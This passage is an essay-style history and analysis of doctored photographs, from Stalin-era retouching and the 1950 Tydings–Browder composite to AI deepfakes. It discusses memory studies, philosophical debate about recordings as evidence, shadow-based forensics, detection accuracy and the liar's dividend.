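King exposed the fakes without any special technique. He collected originals and early printings and compared them with the same scenes in later books. Finding the originals was the hard part. According to *Now you see him* in Maclean's, King eventually came across an untouched copy of Rodchenko's book in Berlin. Adams (2014), in *The vanished and the defaced*, observes that King's book exists only because some unaltered pictures survived in print. Conquest likewise says that researchers would probably have accepted a retouched version if it had been the only one to survive.

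In the Soviet Union in 1940, a comparison like King's would have achieved very little. The evidence was illegal to own, no newspaper could print it, and many people already knew. Kuznetsov's classmates knew Postyshev had been in their textbook because they had torn him out themselves. Finnigan argues that the state wanted citizens to act as if they believed the new version, and could use terror to make them do so whether or not the pictures fooled anyone. That seems right for adults who remembered the purged leaders, but less clearly so for their children or for foreigners. Conquest was astonished that Western specialists who admired the Soviet system had failed to notice that members of Stalin's Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had disappeared. He compared this to British experts on America overlooking the disappearance of half the US cabinet.

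### Did the victims disappear from history?

Farid, a specialist in image forensics, writes in his essay *Photo Forensics* (2015) that dictators understood that taking people out of a photograph could "effectively remove them from history".

Yezhov's case doesn't fit this claim well. The original photograph and the newsreels survive, and art historians have nicknamed him "The Vanishing Commissar". The retouching has probably made him better known today than he would otherwise be. Trotsky is a poor test of the claim, because Soviet propaganda kept portraying him as a villain and cartoonists kept drawing him.

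Famous cases are a biased sample, because people can only recognize an erasure when an original turns up. A completely successful one would be missing from King's book. Tolstaya lists some two dozen people whom the retouchers removed, among them Khalatov, Mekhonoshin and Zorin, and tells readers who don't recognize the names to wonder why. Retouching alone doesn't explain their obscurity, since the state also shot people, removed their books from libraries and falsified the dates of their deaths.

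Psychologists have tested a more modest version of the idea, that a doctored picture of a public event changes what people remember about it. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 Italian volunteers aged 19 to 84 (Medical Xpress, 2007) either original or doctored photographs of two protests. The researchers added crowds to a well-known picture of a lone man facing tanks in Beijing in 1989, and riot police and a masked demonstrator to a picture of a 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. Those who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the turnout. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture recalled more fighting, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join a protest. They were also four times as likely to say that people had died, according to Slate.

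It is unclear how much of this was memory. The student participants were 22 on average, according to a teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, so most had been small children in 1989. They may have reasoned from the picture instead. That hardly weakens the result's relevance to the Soviet case, because a schoolchild who opened the 1949 biography of Stalin had no memories of the 1920s to check it against either.

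Even a crude fake may change what people believe. Nash (2017), in *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, used pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 British royal wedding, with protesters and unrest added. Some participants saw versions that were deliberately clumsy or carried a written disclaimer. Nash concluded that doctored pictures could shift beliefs about an event even when they were obviously not credible, perhaps because they made the scene easier to imagine or left it feeling familiar. But Nash added things to a scene, so the finding may not apply to the removal of Trotsky, where a smudge gives the viewer nothing to imagine.

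*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested AI edits that removed things from photographs as well as edits that added or changed them. In the study, 200 Americans looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four groups of 50 then saw a second set. The control group saw the same photographs again. Another group saw the set with 12 photographs altered by AI, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The third group saw short AI-generated videos made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos made from the altered set. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

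| Second viewing | Average false memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.84 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 |

The edited photographs added one and a half errors to a baseline of more than two, and turning them into videos added almost one more. That is a substantial effect for a single viewing, but participants saw each original for about five seconds, had no personal stake in any of them, and took the test immediately afterwards.

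These experiments concern details such as crowd size or the presence of soldiers. None shows that a picture can make people forget someone they already knew about. Farid's claim is most plausible for minor figures whom later generations could have learned about only from official books, and only if the same government controlled those books.

### The senator and the Communist

In 1950, a US political campaign used a fake photograph to give a false impression of the company a senator kept. Senator Joseph McCarthy had claimed that Communists were working in the State Department. Millard Tydings, a conservative Democrat from Maryland, led the Senate investigation, which dismissed the charges as "a fraud and a hoax". Tydings was up for re-election that November, and McCarthy's staff helped his Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler.

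They joined a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to the radio to a 1940 photograph of Earl Browder, then head of the American Communist Party, giving a speech. In the composite, the two appear to be having a friendly chat. Tydings had not met Browder before Browder testified in the 1950 investigation, according to Ghosts of DC's *How Joe McCarthy’s Doctored Photo Ended Sen. Millard Tydings in 1950* (2026). By then the party had expelled Browder, as Smith College's *I’m about to end this whole man’s career* points out, but the public still knew him as its face.

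The picture ran in *From the Record*, a campaign tabloid issued in the name of "Young Democrats for Butler". The campaign circulated 300,000 copies in the last days before the vote. The caption labeled the picture a composite, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Tydings Affair*. The text also quoted Tydings as saying "Thank you, sir" to Browder at the hearing. Tydings had said this, but only as a courtesy to a witness. Jean Kerr, an aide to McCarthy and later his wife, was delighted when she saw the page proofs. By Bunk's account, she later insisted that the tabloid contained no lies about Tydings.

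Butler won by seven points, and Tydings complained to the Senate. In 1951 a subcommittee of three Democrats and two Republicans condemned the campaign and criticized the part outsiders had played in a Maryland election. The Courier News reported that the subcommittee called the threat such tactics posed to American principles "obvious and frightening". McCarthy answered that he was not surprised at the two Republicans, who had sided against him before. But the subcommittee's report, the U.S. Senate's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950*, held that the Senate needed the strongest evidence before it overturned the choice of a state's voters, and Butler kept his seat.

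Nobody has shown that the photograph cost Tydings the election, though this is often said. It was one item in a tabloid full of accusations, which was itself part of a campaign that attacked Tydings for "whitewashing" Communists in government. Kerr herself thought that his statements at the hearings were a hundred times more damaging than the picture. Tydings at the time blamed his defeat on trouble in Maryland's Democratic Party. He lost by seven points, a wide margin for one picture to account for, and there seems to be no way to separate its effect from the rest.

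The belief that McCarthy had beaten Tydings mattered anyway. Time's *Weighed in the Balance* says the defeat "made Joe a power", because if McCarthy could bring down one of the most conservative and best entrenched senators, no other senator could feel safe.

### The White House picture of January 2026

Elected governments now publish altered photographs too. On 22 January 2026 Kristi Noem, the US secretary of homeland security, posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong looked calm in it. About half an hour later the White House posted the same scene with tears running down her face, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). The image looked realistic and carried no label. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's detector for the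 invisible watermark its AI tools add to pictures initially flagged the image.

Anyone could compare the two versions that day because a cabinet member had published the original. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest that Friday, Fortune (2026) reported. The White House did not defend the altered picture as genuine. An official answered the criticism with "The memes will continue," according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

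## How far the comparison with AI deepfakes holds

Anyone who doubted the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong could compare it with other recordings of the arrest. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2020) argues that public life depends on recordings for checks like this, and that deepfakes could take those checks away.

### Is watching a video like seeing, or like being told?

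People learn most of what they know from others. Rini thinks it is usually reasonable to believe what others say, partly because those who spread falsehoods get a reputation as liars or idiots. Recordings add to the pressure to tell the truth. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini calls this acute correction, but thinks a less visible effect matters more. People who know that a phone or security camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it accurately, even if they are not naturally honest. Both effects make recordings an "epistemic backstop", an independent check on what people say.

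A recording is an independent check only if it doesn't itself rest on somebody's word. Rini thinks that recordings haven't rested on anyone's word until now, because watching a video is close to seeing the event. Once viewers know that a video may be fake, they have to trust whoever made it or estimate how likely a fake is, so the video needs support like any other claim.

Don Fallis, another philosopher, thinks the loss is a matter of degree. According to *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023), he holds that videos used to carry a great deal of information and that deepfakes reduce the amount. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a clip of a minister taking a bribe turns up in half the cases where a minister took one, and in one of every 200 cases where the minister did not. Seeing the clip then multiplies the odds of guilt by 100. If easy faking raises the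 second figure to one in ten, the clip multiplies the odds by only five. The clip is still evidence, but much weaker, even if it is genuine.

Habgood-Coote also thinks the change is one of degree, and he denies that recordings were ever as independent as Rini supposes. Someone who reads a thermometer trusts no particular person but relies on the people who designed and maintain thermometers. People who believe a news photograph similarly rely on a practice with rules. He quotes Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of photography, who says photographs stayed credible after digital editing became easy because news organizations and other professionals punish manipulation. People who make deepfakes break rules that others were already breaking when they cut videos misleadingly or changed their speed. Habgood-Coote argues that anyone who calls this a catastrophe would also have to say that people learned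 nothing from photographs in the past, because faking was so common.

### When everybody faked

One of his main examples comes from 1871, just after the fall of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had held the city that spring. The portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced a series on the Commune's crimes. He photographed the streets and, separately, actors posing as the people involved. He then replaced the actors' heads with those of real communards, pasted the figures onto the street photographs and retouched the result. The caption on one massacre picture gives the street address, date and time. Nobody knows how many buyers believed the pictures, but a historian in the 1930s took them for unaltered photographs of staged events.

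Until the 1880s most illustrated newspapers printed handmade copies of photographs, many of them embellished. Halftone printing, which reproduces a photograph as small dots of ink, then let newspapers print the photographs themselves, but printers still altered them by hand. In 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". Film-makers used toy boats to fake footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War. As late as the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid, illustrated the news with "composographs", composite images that had little to do with the actual events.

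Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher to explain how this changed. In the 1880s "fake" was a neutral word among reporters for adding colorful details to a story. By the late 1890s reporters wanted to be professionals who reported facts, and they had made the word an insult. News photographers followed their example. They told the public that the camera was objective and that they were committed to the truth, and they called colleagues who altered pictures fakers. Doctored news pictures became rarer, and making one now broke a rule of the trade.

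Fears that photographs can no longer be trusted also predate AI. After Mumler's hearing, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph again. In 1985, the *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence.

This history shows that deepfakes have a precedent, but it is less reassuring about how quickly trust recovers. The change Tucher describes took decades, and the *Graphic* ignored it for even longer.

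### Strangers with phones

The rule against faking worked because photojournalists had editors and could lose their jobs if caught. A person who posts a fake from an anonymous account has no editor and no job at risk. Habgood-Coote responds that online communities can police fakes too. Such communities can expose a fake, but they can't fire the person who made it. In 2014, for example, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) looks at a Reddit forum where members examine suspicious pictures together.

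A bigger problem with the reply is that several of the recordings that served as a backstop came from outside any newsroom. Rini's examples include bystander Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination and Nixon's tape, which came from the president's own hidden system. Levy Armstrong's video of her arrest also came from outside a newsroom. Professional norms can't explain why people believed an amateur's film in 1963. A better explanation is that hardly anyone could have faked it. Photographers could make composites almost from the start, but probably no one in 1974 could have faked a convincing conversation in the Oval Office. Most of Habgood-Coote's history concerns still photographs, so it is least informative about the recordings for which Rini's argument is strongest.

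He has another reply, in a footnote, which I think is better than the one about norms.

Sources may be able to check one another without any one of them serving as the foundation for the rest. People could see through the White House picture this way, and the method works whenever several people have recorded an event. It helps much less with a single clip from an unknown account.

### From "superbly janky" to one photograph

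Habgood-Coote also argued that deepfakes were not very good and that good ones were hard to make, which was a fair description in 2022 but no longer holds. In a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky from that year, the head sat off-center on the neck, and in one of Vladimir Putin the teeth popped in and out. Most deepfakes were "superbly janky", and making a good one required a large set of images, knowledge of the software's quirks, a powerful computer and often a skilled impersonator.

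Appert needed actors, a studio and a good deal of painting to make his fakes. According to Rini, the makers of the first deepfakes in 2017 fed their software hundreds of hours of footage of a celebrity. In a spring 2026 lecture at Berkeley, the forensics specialist Hany Farid said that a criminal with no technical skill could impersonate anyone online with one still photograph and ten seconds of audio. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) reprints the lecture from a *New York Times* profile. For *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues generated five-second clips of people speaking with three open-source models. Each clip took about 3, 12 or 33 minutes on a single data-center graphics processor, depending on the model.

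The number of deepfakes has also grown, though counts depend heavily on the definition used. The security firm Deeptrace tracked 15,000 on the web in summer 2019. The Radio 4 programme's figure of eight million for 2025 matches an estimate by another firm, DeepStrike, that Schaper cites in *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos*. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of all widely viewed internet content is fake.

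Some deepfakes can also hold a conversation, which a doctored photograph cannot. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid said that a lawyer on a sensitive case had received a call about it from Farid's number, in Farid's voice. The lawyer grew suspicious and called Farid back, and the two agreed on a code word.

### Shadows that have to meet

Farid's career connects the old fakes with the new ones. He published a catalog of historical tampering, Scientific American's *Digital Forensics*, in 2008, and the full title of his 2015 essay on photo forensics includes the phrase "From Stalin to Oprah". One of his methods grew out of a composite much like the one of Tydings and Browder. During the 2004 presidential election, somebody joined two photographs to put John Kerry beside Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. According to Longreads (2026), Farid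 reasoned that people from different photographs should be lit differently.

Shadows allow a strict version of this test. Light travels in straight lines, so a line from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads back to the light source. An ordinary lens keeps straight lines nearly straight, so an examiner can draw these lines on the picture, for example from the shadow of a hat brim to the brim. With a single light source, all the lines should meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. If one person's lines lead somewhere else, that person probably came from another photograph. Hull's objection to the shadow on a Mumler ghost's face was a rougher form of the same argument. The test can also catch AI images, because a generator may produce shadows that look plausible but have the wrong geometry. The Cottingley fairies would have passed, because the paper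 figures really stood in the light that the photograph shows.

In June 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Farid as saying he was now "drawing lines for shadows and doing geometry in my head" for every image he saw, and that he trusted none of them (quoted in The Orcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*). PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) reports that he had begun to fail his own tests. He still believed he could solve almost any case given time. Both can be true, because measuring a shadow is different from glancing at one, but the time needed is a problem. Farid put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds and said that "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over".

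### What people and software can still tell

Farid also predicted that human vision would be "utterly useless" for this purpose within a year or two. In the best recent measurements, people performed poorly, but not quite that poorly. Shykula and colleagues showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, over 232 sessions. Each session had 30 clips, half of them fake, drawn from a new collection and two older ones. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the AI fakes in the new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older two. They correctly accepted 76.0% of the real clips in the new collection.

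The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which is better than the researchers' description of "near chance" suggests. They called real clips fake only 24% of the time, so if they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have caught about 24% of the fakes. Averaging their scores on real and fake clips gives 64%. They did little better than guessing on clips that one open-source model, LTX 2.3, had made from a still frame of a real video, catching only 25.2% of them.

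Nine detection programs, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces, also did poorly. Each program's score was how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The programs scored between 76% and 94% on one of the older collections, but between 44% and 70% on the new one. Retraining can evidently help detectors catch up, but not reliably. Retraining one program on clips from a single newer generator raised its score to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, but left it at 70% on the fourth. Retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average score.

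Detectors of still images also do worse on images from new generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the best detector was right 99.8% of the time on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Twelve detector set-ups scored between 48.6% and 76.4% on images from the recent GPT-Image-2.

People have done better with portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that 1,667 adults judged 85% correctly, with averages of 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. The fakes came from generators available in July 2025, so people may do worse with newer ones. The researchers also gave 198 of the portraits to 19 general-purpose AI models, which scored between 58.3% and 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught every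 fake but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake, and Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of them fake. Farid compares a detector with many false alarms to a car alarm, which people learn to ignore. Such a detector could also give someone an excuse to dismiss a real picture.

### Pictures that nobody has to believe

Detecting deepfakes does little to help the people they have hurt most consistently. Of the deepfakes that Deeptrace tracked in 2019, 96% were pornographic. As Habgood-Coote points out, viewers can usually work out that a famous actress did not make such a film.

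He sees a precedent in the composographs. The *Evening Graphic*, nicknamed the "porno-graphic", often printed sexualized pictures of women. In January 1927 it illustrated the marital scandal of "Peaches" and "Daddy" Browning with a composograph whose caption compared the scene to the House of Usher. Readers could enjoy the picture at the couple's expense without believing it showed a real event. But the *Graphic* needed a scandal that would sell newspapers, whereas someone with a "nudify" app can target anyone they have a photograph of.

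A sexual deepfake can harm a woman even when everyone who watches it knows it is fake. She may suffer distress and humiliation, and still have to work with colleagues who have seen it. The video can also damage her career or be used to blackmail her. Habgood-Coote argues that such videos also harm women in general, because they treat women's faces and bodies as interchangeable parts.

In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that a sexual deepfake can wrong its target without harming her. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which a man makes a deepfake that nobody else, including the woman in it, can ever discover. Kirkpatrick thinks the man has still wronged her, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without breaking anything, because he has made a decision about her likeness that was hers to make. On this view, a private fantasy is different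 because it isn't made from her pictures. Kirkpatrick admits that some readers will not share the intuition. Even so, he points out that in ordinary cases, as in the imaginary one, labeling the video as AI-generated would remove the deception but not the woman's grounds for complaint.

Removing the pictures is also hard. Platforms can block known abuse images by matching their digital fingerprints, and Farid helped build one such system. This works fairly well when the same files keep circulating, but he says a person with a generator "can make 100 more in the next 30 seconds". He would rather pressure the companies that host the apps, sell them and process the payments. Habgood-Coote likewise thought cutting off the money and the tools might work better than detection.

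### Calling a true recording fake

Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss a true recording as fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. It did not help Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official whom a reporter accused of sexual harassment in 2018. When she released a recording, he said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because "I can only hear my voice through my own body". He soon had to resign.

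The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real politicians' scandals and then saw responses the researchers wrote, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. When the evidence was a written report, both kinds raised support for the politician and worked better than apologizing or keeping quiet, but they were largely ineffective against video.

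This is good evidence that video still had something like the special standing Rini describes. But the surveys came before the video generators of 2026, and the result may not last if voters learn how easy it has become to make a convincing clip.

In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was, CBS News reported. Few American viewers would take the Iranian government's word for such a video, and it was not made under any newsroom's rules, so its value as evidence depended on whether independent examiners could check the footage.
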